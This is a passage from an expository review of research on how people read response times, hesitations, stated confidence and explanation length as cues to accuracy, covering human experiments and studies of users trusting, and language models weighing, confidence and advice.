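Better evidence for the second inference comes from speech. *Speech Disfluencies and Hand Gestures as Metacognitive Cues* describes earlier research in which people said "uh" and "um" more when they were unsure of an answer, so these sounds have some validity as a cue. In *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, Brennan and Williams (1995) asked whether listeners are sensitive to them. In-Mind's *When conversations flow* summarizes their finding that speakers seem more knowledgeable when they answer at once, and less so when they say "uh" or "um" or stay silent for too long.

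A delay can be more useful to the listener than to the speaker. In the earlier example of 1,000 problems, a student who could already tell easy problems from hard ones learned nothing from response time. A listener knows much less about how hard the question was for the speaker, so the delay can help them judge that.

Listeners can also misread a pause, because doubt is only one possible cause. *The Role of Fillers* (2010) notes that hesitation affects how honest speakers seem and how comfortable with the topic. How listeners interpret a hesitation also depends on what they know about the speaker. By 30 months, children who hear an "uh" look toward an object that is unfamiliar or hard to describe, as if expecting the speaker to name it. This expectation disappears if the speaker often forgets the names of ordinary things, since the hesitation then has another explanation.

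### Memory, mistakes and easy puzzles

Those findings about young children come from the introduction to *Thinking takes time* (Richardson and Keil, 2022). In that paper, Richardson and Keil tested what older children and adults infer from speed. Participants learned a puzzle in which a character has to collect every treasure on a map by the shortest route, without taking two of the same color or shape in a row. They then watched other players look at a map and signal, after about 3 or 20 seconds, that they had found the route.

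In the first experiment, 90 children and 45 adults judged whether each player was remembering the route from the day before or working it out for the first time. In the second, another 90 children and 45 adults, who knew the players had never played before, judged whether each had made a mistake or found the right route. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 4, with a midpoint of 2.5.

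| Age | Remembering (1) or working it out (4): after 3 seconds | After 20 seconds | Mistaken (1) or correct (4): after 3 seconds | After 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–7 | 2.13 | 2.75 | 2.24 | 2.49 |
| 8–10 | 1.80 | 3.21 | 2.19 | 2.66 |
| Adults | 1.47 | 3.45 | 1.77 | 2.76 |

People took a quick answer as a sign of memory when memory was possible, and as a sign of a mistake otherwise. But in the second experiment, the difference between fast and slow players was not significant for the youngest children, and even adults only leaned slightly toward believing the slow players. They were right to be cautious, because 20 seconds was too short to solve these puzzles except by luck.

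Speed could also suggest cheating. Participants in the first experiment met two new players, one of whom wore goggles that displayed the solution. When one player finished in 3 seconds, 71% of the youngest group and 91% of the adults thought that player was the one cheating.

When two players had both solved the same puzzle correctly, the 8- to 10-year-olds thought the faster one was better at the game, but younger children and adults were just as likely to pick the slower one. Richardson and Keil suggest that the adults attributed the fast solution to a lucky guess.

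In a third experiment, 96 children aged 6 to 8 and 32 adults guessed whether a player was looking at an easy puzzle or a hard one. Every age group guessed the easy puzzle more often when the player was quick. They also thought a quick solution was more likely to be right if the puzzle was easy. The experimenters varied the delay and never mentioned it, so these experiments are good evidence that people use another person's response time as a cue.

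But people see a quick answer as careless only if they realize that the question needs care. *Using metacognitive cues to infer others' thinking* (Mata and Almeida, 2014) used problems with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 cents together, and the bat costs 100 cents more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

Fifty people predicted whether others would solve four such problems, then tried the problems themselves. For two problems, they read that the other person had thought carefully, for example that they "took quite some time" before responding, and for the other two they read a description that suggested a hasty or intuitive answer. The 11 participants who solved all four problems expected the careful people to get an average of 1.82 of their two problems right and the hasty people 0.64. Participants who solved none made almost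 no distinction (1.58 and 1.50).

Only one of the four kinds of description was about speed. The others were about distraction, second thoughts and the person's usual way of thinking, so the result does not show how much speed mattered by itself. But it suggests that the two inferences are connected because people who noticed the trap knew that a good answer would take time, and could interpret someone else's speed accordingly.

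### Learning from other people's decision times

Someone who knows what a delay means can use it to make better decisions. Frydman and Krajbich (2022) tested this in *Using Response Times to Infer Others' Private Information* with 72 students, who played a guessing game in groups of eight. In each round, the right answer was A or B with equal probability, and each student received a private hint that was correct two-thirds of the time. The students guessed one after another and could see all the earlier guesses but not the hints behind them. They earned a dollar for guessing correctly.

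Suppose the first two students both guess A. A third student whose hint points to B should still guess A, because two hints outweigh one. Everyone after that should also guess A, whatever their own hints, so nobody can infer those hints from the guesses. Economists call this an information cascade. If the first two hints are wrong, the whole group can guess wrong.

When a student guesses with the majority, the response time can indicate whether their hint agreed with it, which the guess alone doesn't show. In rounds where students could not see each other's times, those who went along with the majority averaged 1.9 seconds when their hint agreed with it and 3.9 seconds when it did not.

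The fourth student in the example also has a hint that says B. Each hint doubles the odds of the answer it favors. The first two hints make the odds 4 to 1 for A, and the fourth student's own hint reduces them to 2 to 1, or a 67% chance that A is right. If the third student guessed A slowly enough to show that their hint said B, the odds fall to 1 to 1. If they guessed quickly enough to show that their hint said A, the odds rise to 4 to 1, or 80%.

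In half of the rounds, the screen also showed how long each earlier student had taken. Students whose hint conflicted with the earlier guesses were more likely to follow it if the student just before them had been slow. Seeing the times did not significantly raise their earnings overall. It helped modestly when the first two hints were wrong, but that happens in only about one round in nine.

The students took about as long to answer whether or not others could see their response times, and they had no reason to mislead anyone, because other people's guesses did not affect their pay. In bargaining, though, a buyer has a reason to fake a quick refusal. Konovalov and Krajbich (2023), in *Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings*, found that buyers rejected an offer more slowly when they were giving up more by rejecting it, so a seller who noticed the delay could work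 out how much the buyer valued the item. If buyers faked quick refusals, response time would become a less valid cue.

Neuroscience News reports an experiment in which people learned how others preferred to treat someone else from only the options and how long each decision took, without seeing the decisions themselves. Their predictions were better when they saw the decisions too.

### Doubt or careful thought

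Someone may take a long time because the question is hard for them or because they are being careful. The model of accumulating evidence described earlier shows why the difference matters. Let m be the average rate at which evidence for the right answer arrives, and b the amount of evidence the person requires before answering. With noise of variance 1 per second,

average response time = (b/m) × tanh(bm)

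odds of being right = e^(2bm),

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 toward 1 as bm increases. The table applies these formulas to a hasty person (b = 1) and a careful one (b = 2), leaving out the time needed to see the question and deliver the answer.

| | Easy question (m = 2) | Hard question (m = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Hasty person | 0.5 seconds, 98% right | 0.9 seconds, 73% right |
| Careful person | 1.0 seconds, over 99.9% right | 3.0 seconds, 88% right |

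Each person's slower answers are less accurate because they come from harder questions, but on either question the slower answer is more accurate because it comes from the more careful person. An observer who knows only that someone took about a second cannot tell whether a hasty person had a hard question or a careful person had an easy one. Frydman and Krajbich use the same kind of model to explain why some researchers associate long response times with effort and accuracy, and others with difficult decisions.

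*A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences* (Gates, Callaway and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a friend who immediately chooses a movie over a hike but hesitates between a movie and a museum. The friend probably likes museums more than hiking. In the paper's experiments, people made inferences like this, but drew weaker conclusions from response times when they knew the person choosing was being careless.

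In Medical Xpress' *When to break from the herd* (2021), Krajbich gives the example that people may become less sure about getting a vaccine if their friends hesitated before getting one. But Krajbich also says that a slower choice may sometimes be more thoughtful. The friends might have hesitated because they had doubts, or because they were reading about the vaccine.

### When a colleague or an algorithm is slow

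People may prefer a slow answer for difficult work. In one study from *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020), 486 people imagined working in sales and received forecasts from either a colleague or an algorithm. They read that each forecast had arrived quickly (for example, "immediately") or slowly (for example, "after a long pause"), then rated its likely accuracy from 1 to 7.

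| Source of the forecast | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 3.34 | 4.85 |
| Algorithm | 4.91 | 4.69 |

When forecasts came slowly, people judged an algorithm's to be slightly less accurate but a colleague's to be much more accurate. Listeners infer the opposite about a person who pauses before answering a trivia question. This may be because people expect a forecast to take work, while they usually either know a fact or don't.

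Efendić et al. explain the difference between colleagues and algorithms by how hard the task seems for each. Of the participants asked about people, 81% said that forecasting sales was difficult for a human, while 79% of those asked about algorithms said it was easy for an algorithm. Participants thought both colleagues and algorithms had put in more effort when they were slow. They rated a colleague's forecast as more accurate when they thought more effort had gone into it, but for the algorithm, perceived effort and accuracy were unrelated.

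This explains why slowness did not help the algorithm, but not why it hurt. Efendić and colleagues suggest that people may take an algorithm's slowness as a sign of a bug, though they did not test this.

In two smaller studies, with 100 people each, participants were told how hard each forecast was. An easy one was based on nine or ten pieces of information and a very difficult one on one or two. Participants judged slow forecasts more accurate than fast ones when the task was difficult. When it was easy, they judged slow forecasts less accurate in one study and no different in the other.

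The researchers conclude that difficulty matters more than whether the forecast comes from a person or an algorithm. But slowness still helped colleagues more than algorithms in both studies, so the perceived difficulty of these forecasts did not fully explain the results. In an exception to the paper's title, people in a supplementary study rated an algorithm of average expertise as more accurate when it was slow.

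People rated slow algorithms lower than fast ones, and the gap grew as they saw more predictions. Another 236 people rated 12 football predictions from an algorithm that was either always fast or always slow. The fast algorithm's ratings were 0.44 points higher on the first prediction (4.77 against 4.33) and 0.78 points higher on the last (4.74 against 3.96).

Response time also affected choices with money at stake. In the final study, 200 people saw 12 football predictions, each with a response time of either about 1 to 3 seconds or about 11 to 13. They picked three and earned a small bonus for each that came true. Of their 600 picks, 63.5% were fast predictions, even though the researchers had assigned the times at random, so speed was unrelated to accuracy. The share was 67.6% among Americans and 59.3% among British participants, who knew the league better. People may rely more on response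 time when they have less other information.

### Waiting for a chatbot

These participants mostly read about delays or saw them as numbers. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) made people wait. Their 240 participants each did three tasks with help from GPT-4o, then the default model in the free version of ChatGPT. Some had writing tasks, such as thinking up a slogan, and others had advice tasks, such as comparing job offers. Each person waited the same time for every reply to begin, either 2, 9 or 20 seconds, and the text then appeared at the same speed for everyone.

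Participants rated replies that took 2 seconds as less thoughtful (5.76 on a 7-point scale) than replies that took 9 seconds (6.09) or 20 seconds (6.11). They also rated the 2-second replies as less useful than the 9-second ones (6.19 against 6.44), but not significantly less useful than the 20-second ones. The delay had no significant effect on trust, which averaged between 5.80 and 6.19 across the groups, or on how many prompts people sent.

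These effects are small, and the delay affected only two of the seven qualities that participants rated. Tan and colleagues also excluded 63 people whose typical wait was more than 20% longer than intended. That limit allowed an extra 4 seconds in the slowest group but only 0.4 seconds in the fastest, so the exclusions may have made the groups less comparable.

The participants' comments help explain the higher ratings for thoughtfulness. Of the 140 who noticed a delay, about 45% said it made little or no difference and 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Another 14% suspected a technical problem, most often after long waits and in advice tasks. The experimenters' software had set the delay, so it was not evidence of thought. A delay is informative when a reasoning model takes longer because it writes a longer trace, but longer traces tend to go with errors.

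Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, had 68 people check facts with a language model and found that the timing of its displayed reasoning had no significant effect on their trust in the information or how often they accepted its answers. One group saw the reasoning together with the answer, a second saw it after a short delay, and a third had to click to see it. Average trust was 3.92, 3.91 and 4.03 out of 5, respectively, and people accepted 89%, 95% and 88% of the answers.

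That result is weak evidence about response time, because the delay applied to the reasoning, not the answer. With only about 23 people per group, the study could also have missed a modest effect. People did trust the model less when its reasoning contained an error or ended with a sentence expressing doubt.

In spoken conversation, people have less patience. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025), people talked to virtual reality characters that replied after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. Delays made the experience worse, especially beyond 4 seconds. The characters seemed more responsive when they filled the gap with a thoughtful gesture and a phrase such as "Hmm, let's see", but a loading icon and sound did not significantly help. The characters did this regardless of the underlying model's confidence,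 so their "hmm" didn't indicate doubt, as a person's can.

### Why the results differ

The studies of algorithms and chatbots seem to disagree about whether slowness is good or bad, partly because they asked people about different things. Thoughtfulness is similar to effort, and people in both Efendić and colleagues' and Tan and colleagues' studies thought slower systems had put in more effort. Neither study found that this impression made people trust the system more.

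People may also have thought one task was harder than the other. A sales forecast looks like a calculation, which a computer should finish at once. Advice on a career decision seems to need more thought, so a nine-second pause may seem reasonable. This would fit Efendić and colleagues' finding that slowness helps when a task seems difficult, but Tan and colleagues did not ask participants how hard they thought the tasks were for an AI.

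Tan and colleagues' participants could also judge the content of the replies. Someone who receives only a forecast has little to judge until the event happens, so they may rely more on the delay. The difference between American and British participants in the football study is consistent with this.

What people infer from a delay also depends on the usual pace of the exchange. A pause of more than four seconds is awkward in speech, but people are used to waiting for a written reply. Researchers could test these explanations together by having the same chatbot do easy and hard tasks at different speeds and asking people about its effort and accuracy each time.

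A delay can also affect the user's thinking. Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, argue that a slower response may be better when an algorithm helps with an important decision, such as whether to consider someone for parole. The user might form their own opinion while waiting. In Tan and colleagues' study, however, only five people said they used the wait productively, for instance to plan their next question.

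### Would a language model use someone else's delay?

The observers in all of these experiments were people. A language model can also be an observer, for example when it reads an interview and decides which answers to believe. But it can use a speaker's delay only if the text records it, as a timestamp, an "um" or a remark that the speaker hesitated.

Human writing often describes people hesitating because they are unsure, and people taking time to work carefully. A language model could learn from its training text to associate slow answers with both doubt and care, but this would not show that its confidence in someone's answer depends on those associations.

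Descriptions like Mata and Almeida's could be used to test whether a language model treats a person's response time as a cue to accuracy. A researcher could show the model a question and a person's answer, add that the person replied "almost immediately" or "after a long pause", and ask how likely the answer is to be right. Only the description would differ, so a consistent difference in the model's estimates would be strong evidence that it uses the cue. The questions would need to be ones the model can't answer itself, because otherwise it could judge the answer without using the response time.

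The researcher could also vary how hard the question is, as Richardson and Keil did. A model that only associates hesitation with doubt would rate every slow answer as less likely to be right. A model that judged as the adults did would treat a quick solution as suspicious if the puzzle was hard but accept it if the puzzle was easy. Attributing the same delay to a person in some prompts and to an algorithm in others would show whether the model also rates slow algorithms lower, as people do.

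Even a clear result would not show that a model uses the length of its own reasoning in the same way, because the model would have to estimate that length rather than read it in the prompt.

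## How stated confidence enters another's beliefs

A delay is only an indirect sign of how sure someone is. People and language models can also simply state their confidence, and whoever hears it must decide how much weight to give it. Steyvers and Peters argue that people may get this wrong when the speaker is a model. Their argument has four steps:

1. People decide how far to believe someone from cues such as hedged wording, the length of an answer and response time.
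2. Language models probably do not use these cues in the same way.
3. People assume, at least in part, that a model's confidence forms as a person's would. Steyvers and Peters imply this without quite saying it.
4. People may therefore give a model's confidence too much or too little weight.

People's judgments changed when experimenters altered another person's response time, or the wording and length of a model's explanation, which is direct evidence that people use these cues. For response time, however, Steyvers and Peters cite only Tullis's 2018 trivia experiments, described in the previous section, which did not test the effect of altering it.

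There is much less evidence about models. Steyvers and Peters cite no evidence for their claim that models use response time differently, and they word it cautiously. Their claim is also about how people and models judge other people, whereas a user needs to know what a model's confidence in its own answer depends on. Whether that confidence depends on the length of the reasoning trace is still largely untested.

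People do not treat a model exactly as they treat a person. In Efendić and colleagues' experiments, taking longer made a person's forecast seem more accurate, but not an algorithm's.

A difference in cues also doesn't have to lead a user to give a model's stated confidence the wrong weight. A user who has learned that a model is right 70% of the time when its stated confidence is 90% can treat every 90% as 70% without knowing what the number is based on. The basis matters when the user combines the number with other cues, or asks a kind of question on which the model has no track record.

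### Updating a belief on advice

The rule for combining a belief with advice is simplest in odds:

odds after the advice = odds before × (chance of this advice if the recommended answer is right) / (chance of this advice if it is wrong).

Suppose a listener has no idea which of two answers is right, so the odds are 1 to 1. An adviser who is right 70% of the time, whichever answer is correct, recommends one of them. The odds for that answer become 0.7/0.3, or 7 to 3, which is a 70% chance. If the listener had initially given that answer a 20% chance, the odds would become 1/4 × 7/3 = 7/12, which is a 37% chance. This calculation should use how often the advice turns out to be right, which may differ from the confidence the adviser states.

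Now suppose the advice came quickly, and the listener doubles the odds that it is right, as a quick reply from a person might justify. This raises the listener's belief from 70% to 82% (odds of 14 to 3). If this adviser's speed is unrelated to its accuracy, the belief should have stayed at 70%. Over 100 such questions, the listener would expect 82 right answers and get 70.

The opposite error is to count an informative cue twice. Suppose a person gives two-thirds of their right answers quickly but only one-third of their wrong ones. A quick answer then doubles the odds that the answer is right, and a slow one halves them. On one question, the odds from memory alone are 7 to 3, and the person adjusts for their own speed before saying how sure they are. The table shows what happens if a listener, who again starts from even odds, adjusts for speed a second time.

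| | Confidence the speaker states | Listener's belief after counting speed again |
|---|---|---|
| Quick answer | 82% | 90% |
| Slow answer | 54% | 37% |

After a slow answer, this listener favors the other option, even though the speaker's 54% was correct. People seem to take their own response time into account, at least partly, when they state their confidence, so a listener who hears both a long pause and a number should mostly go by the number.

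A user who relies only on a reasoning model's stated confidence may miss information in the length of its reasoning trace. In most of Devic and colleagues' tests, combining the two gave a better measure of uncertainty than stated confidence alone.

The rule also assumes that the adviser's evidence is separate from the listener's. If Ana and Ben read the same article about Australia, Ana learns little from Ben's agreement.

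### How people pool confidence

In *Optimally interacting minds* (2010), Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues tested how well two people can combine what they have seen. Both members of a pair watched two brief displays, each with six striped patches. In one display, a single patch had slightly higher contrast than the rest, and each person privately chose which display contained it. If they disagreed, they talked until they settled on a joint answer.

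The researchers measured sensitivity, which is higher for people who can detect smaller differences in contrast. They compared each pair's joint sensitivity with four predictions, each based on a different assumption about what the partners share. The partners' individual sensitivities are written s₁ and s₂.

| What the partners share | Joint sensitivity | If they have 1 and 1 | If they have 1 and 0.3 |
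|---|---|---|---|
| Only their choices, with disagreements settled by chance | (s₁ + s₂)/2 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Their choices, while learning from feedback who is better | the larger of s₁ and s₂ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Their confidence | (s₁ + s₂)/√2 | 1.41 | 0.92 |
| What they saw and how reliable it was | √(s₁² + s₂²) | 1.41 | 1.04 |

Fifteen pairs with similar sensitivities did better together than their better member alone, so they must have shared more than their choices. With another 11 pairs, the researchers secretly added noise to the displays, sometimes for only one partner. When the noise was unequal, talking gave the pairs no reliable benefit. Pairs in which one partner's sensitivity was less than about 40% of the other's mostly did worse than the better partner alone, as the formula for shared confidence predicts.

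Pairs had to talk to do better than their better member. Fourteen pairs who could see only each other's choices did no better than that member, even though they learned the right answer every time. Another 11 pairs talked and did better without ever learning the right answers.

The partners talked freely, so the evidence that they shared confidence is that the formula fitted their results. Bahrami and colleagues acknowledge that the pairs might have exchanged more than confidence and used the extra information badly.

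*What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* explains why talking can worsen the decisions of partners with unequal ability. A person's confidence is the ratio of how strong the evidence looked to how noisy their perception is. A listener who hears "fairly sure" can't separate the two, and so gives a poor observer's "fairly sure" as much weight as a good observer's. *The role of metacognition in human social interactions* reports that this loss disappeared when partners used a nonverbal system that the experimenters supplied, but partners of similar ability then gained less than they did from free conversation.

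Later work found further limits. *Making better decisions in groups* describes an equality bias, in which members of small groups give every opinion the same weight even if some members are less able. They also tend to match each other's expressed confidence, which hides differences in ability even more. *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence* points out that people can mean different things by the same words or numbers.

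Pooling also fails when the more confident person tends to be wrong. *Does interaction matter?* mentions a finding that choosing the more confident of two answers, without any discussion, can be more accurate than relying on either person's own answers. But according to *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*, Koriat found that pairs keep relying on confidence when it is misleading, and then do worse than one person alone. If Ana is sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia and Ben hesitantly suggests Canberra, they will probably settle on Sydney. Ben might still persuade Ana with a good argument, since *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* notes that someone who knows the right answer can sometimes persuade others without sounding confident.

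### Correcting for an adviser's confidence

If people can learn how an adviser's confidence relates to accuracy, they could correct for it. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues tested this with 89 people and seven artificial advisers in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (2026). Participants judged the direction of moving dots and rated their confidence. They then saw an adviser's judgment and confidence, and gave a final answer.

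The researchers built the advisers from each participant's own earlier performance. One adviser matched the participant exactly. Two differed only in accuracy, one 20 percentage points better and the other 20 points worse, and two differed only in average confidence, by the same amount. For the last two, the researchers changed how closely confidence followed accuracy, with a correlation of about 0.7 for one and zero for the other. Participants worked with each adviser for 54 trials and learned the right answer after each trial.

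Participants adjusted to the different advisers, which generally made them more accurate. But they were still much less accurate than a statistical model that made the best use of the same information. They gave their own judgment and confidence too much weight, and did not consistently apply what they knew about an adviser to individual pieces of advice. These errors persisted in a second experiment, in which participants received descriptions of both the adviser's traits and their own. So a warning that a model is overconfident would probably help users less than it should.

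Such a warning would also be hard to word accurately. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that current models are overconfident on average, most of all on hard tests, but substantially underconfident on easy ones. A user who lowered every stated confidence by the same amount would make it less accurate on easy questions.

Models also differ from each other. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, by Cash and colleagues, three models that predicted their own performance were overconfident every time, while a fourth, Sonnet, was underconfident in both studies that included it.

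Users may misjudge a model's stated confidence if they interpret it as they would a person's. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* that people and models are similarly biased when they are certain of an answer, but that as certainty falls, the models' overconfidence rises sharply relative to people's. A model's "60%" may therefore need a larger correction than a person's.

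### What users infer from a model's explanation

Models often give an answer and an explanation without saying how confident they are. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well users can judge such answers. Each of 301 participants in the United States saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

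The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which users could not see. They measured this confidence as the token probability of the chosen option for the exam questions, and as the probability of "true" in a true-or-false query for the trivia questions.

In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' default explanations. In the second, 179 people read explanations of three lengths that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The researchers assigned these phrases regardless of the model's internal confidence. They then selected the ratings for which the phrase matched that confidence, to estimate how users would do if the two always matched. The last column of the table shows this estimate.

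| Model | Measure | Model's internal confidence | Users, default explanation | Users, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Calibration error | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM 2 | Calibration error | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o mini | Calibration error | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-3.5 | AUROC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | AUROC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | AUROC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

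With the default explanations, users could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal confidence separated them fairly well. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap. The difference in calibration error, which they call the calibration gap, was large for the exam questions, where users mostly overestimated the models' accuracy, and small for the trivia questions.

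Some of the users' overconfidence may have arisen because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-4o mini got 63% of the selected trivia questions right, compared with 85% of a larger sample, so a user who roughly knew its usual accuracy would have overestimated it here. The selection matters less for the discrimination gap, because users and models faced the same questions.

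Users were also more confident in an answer after a long explanation than after a short one, and least confident after a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Length did not help users tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements. Because the researchers fixed the answer and chose the length, this is good evidence that people rely on length, an invalid cue.

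The improvement from matched wording is less certain than the effect of length, because no user worked with a model that matched its words to its confidence. The researchers also used the same ratings to choose the cutoffs between the three phrases. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" covered everything up to 65% and "sure" began above 75%. But the choice of cutoffs doesn't explain the whole improvement, since the average over all the cutoffs they tried for GPT-3.5 was better than the default (an AUROC of 0.649 and a calibration error of 0.203). A third experiment, with 81 people and explanations that expressed doubt in more varied ways, gave similar results.

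Matched wording made people's confidence more accurate but did not improve their answers. When they had to answer the exam questions themselves, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. Their accuracy did not improve because they rarely knew enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one, though in everyday use they could have looked it up.

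These experiments support the part of Steyvers and Peters's argument that says users rely on wording and length and end up with the wrong confidence. But they don't show that this happens because users assume that models form confidence as people do. Long explanations can also be persuasive when people write them. Users also never saw a number from the model, so we can infer little from the results about how they would treat a stated "90%".

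Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model's explanation might sound more certain than its internal confidence warrants. Developers train models on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer long and detailed explanations. Also, once a model has written an answer, it may then write whatever text best supports it. Steyvers and Peters add that people often prefer responses that sound confident, which could teach models to leave out expressions of uncertainty. As a possible remedy, they mention work by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, who rewarded a model during training for conveying its uncertainty accurately to a listener.

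### When a model receives the advice

A model must also decide how much weight to give advice, for example when a user disagrees with its answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested this, mainly with Gemma 3 12B, in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. A later version appeared in 2026 as *Competing biases underlie overconfidence and underconfidence in LLMs*.

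Gemma answered 2,000 two-option questions about the latitude of cities. The researchers then asked each question again, telling Gemma that another language model with a given accuracy, from 50% to 100%, had also answered. They invented this adviser, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. They also either showed Gemma its own first answer or replaced it with "xx", which hid it completely. Researchers can't do this with a person who remembers their first answer.

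Gemma's confidence was measured from token probabilities adjusted to match accuracy. The odds rule gives the confidence Gemma should have in its first answer after the advice. The table shows how far its actual confidence was above or below this level on average.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Agrees | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Disagrees | −0.30 | +0.09 |

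Showing Gemma its own answer raised its confidence by about 21 percentage points, even without advice. This resembles counting a cue twice, because the answer came from information the model could already use. Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when the answer was shown and in 32.5% when it was hidden.

The effect depended on whether the visible answer was presented as Gemma's own. When the researchers attributed it to another model, Gemma changed its answer about as often as when they hid the answer (33.2% and 31.3%). *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found a similar bias in six recent open models, whose confidence was up to 26% higher for their own answers than for identical answers from a user. Presenting a model's answer as the user's reduced the model's overconfidence.

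When its first answer was hidden, Gemma changed its confidence about 2.6 times as much as the odds rule requires after advice that disagreed, and 1.1 times as much after advice that agreed. Suppose Gemma is 80% sure and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. The odds should fall from 4 to 4 × 3/7 = 12/7, or 63% confidence. A drop 2.6 times as large would leave its confidence at about 36%, so it would switch to the other answer.

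Gemma even followed worthless advice. An adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-option question is only guessing, so its advice should not affect Gemma's answer. Gemma still changed its answer more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above about 77%.

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that models are both stubborn and too sensitive to criticism. In an ordinary conversation, though, a model can see its previous answer. When Gemma could see its answer, the two biases roughly canceled out, leaving it slightly too confident after contrary advice. The researchers calculated that Gemma still gave the advice about twice the proper weight, but only after they subtracted the average boost in confidence from seeing its own answer. That calculation assumes that the boost is the same size whether or not someone disagrees.

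GPT-4o also showed both biases. OpenAI's o1-preview also tended to keep its answers when they were visible, but the researchers couldn't obtain the token probabilities needed to test how it weighed advice. These models are now old, and the main test used questions with only two options. Kumaran and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences makes models defer to others, but did not test this. Deference alone would not explain why agreement had so little effect.

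This can mislead a user who treats the model as an independent adviser. Suppose Ana tells a model that she thinks the capital of Australia is Sydney, and the model drops its own answer and agrees. If this makes her more confident, she is counting her own opinion twice, since the model may have changed its answer only because she disagreed. She would learn more by asking the question in a new conversation without mentioning her opinion.

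Models can also misjudge how sure someone else is. Steyvers and Peters describe work by Belém and colleagues in which recent models translated phrases such as "probably" into numbers much as people do, but were worse than people at separating a speaker's belief from their own. For example, a model that reads "Ben thinks the capital of Australia is probably Sydney" might underestimate how sure Ben is because it has learned that the capital is Canberra.

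### Waiting times, traces and explanations

Users can notice how long a model takes to answer and how much it writes, but similar delays and lengths can have different causes. The table compares what three of these causes indicate about accuracy with what people inferred in the experiments.

| What the user notices | What it indicates about the answer | What people inferred |
|---|---|---|
| A delay that the experimenters chose | Nothing | Tan and colleagues: a little more thought, but no clear change in trust. Efendić and colleagues: a slightly less accurate algorithm |
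| A long reasoning trace before the answer | A higher chance of error | Neither of these studies tested this |
| A long explanation after a fixed answer | Nothing | Steyvers and colleagues: a higher chance of being right |

A long reasoning trace and an unrelated delay, such as one from a busy server, can make a user wait equally long, but only the trace should change the user's confidence in the answer. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and that it produces a long trace before half of its wrong answers but only a fifth of its right ones. A long trace then multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which lowers them from 4 to 1.6, or a 62% chance. If a busy server caused the wait, the chance is still 80%. A user who took the wait as a sign of careful thought and raised the odds by half would be 86% confident in either case.

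This last user is hypothetical, because in Tan and colleagues' study longer waits did not clearly raise trust. Their software also delayed easy and hard requests equally, so participants could not learn that errors can be more common after longer waits.

With a real reasoning model, the wait would be partly informative. The length of the reasoning trace would be a better guide if the service shows all of it, but the user would still have to compare it with the usual length of the model's traces on similar questions.
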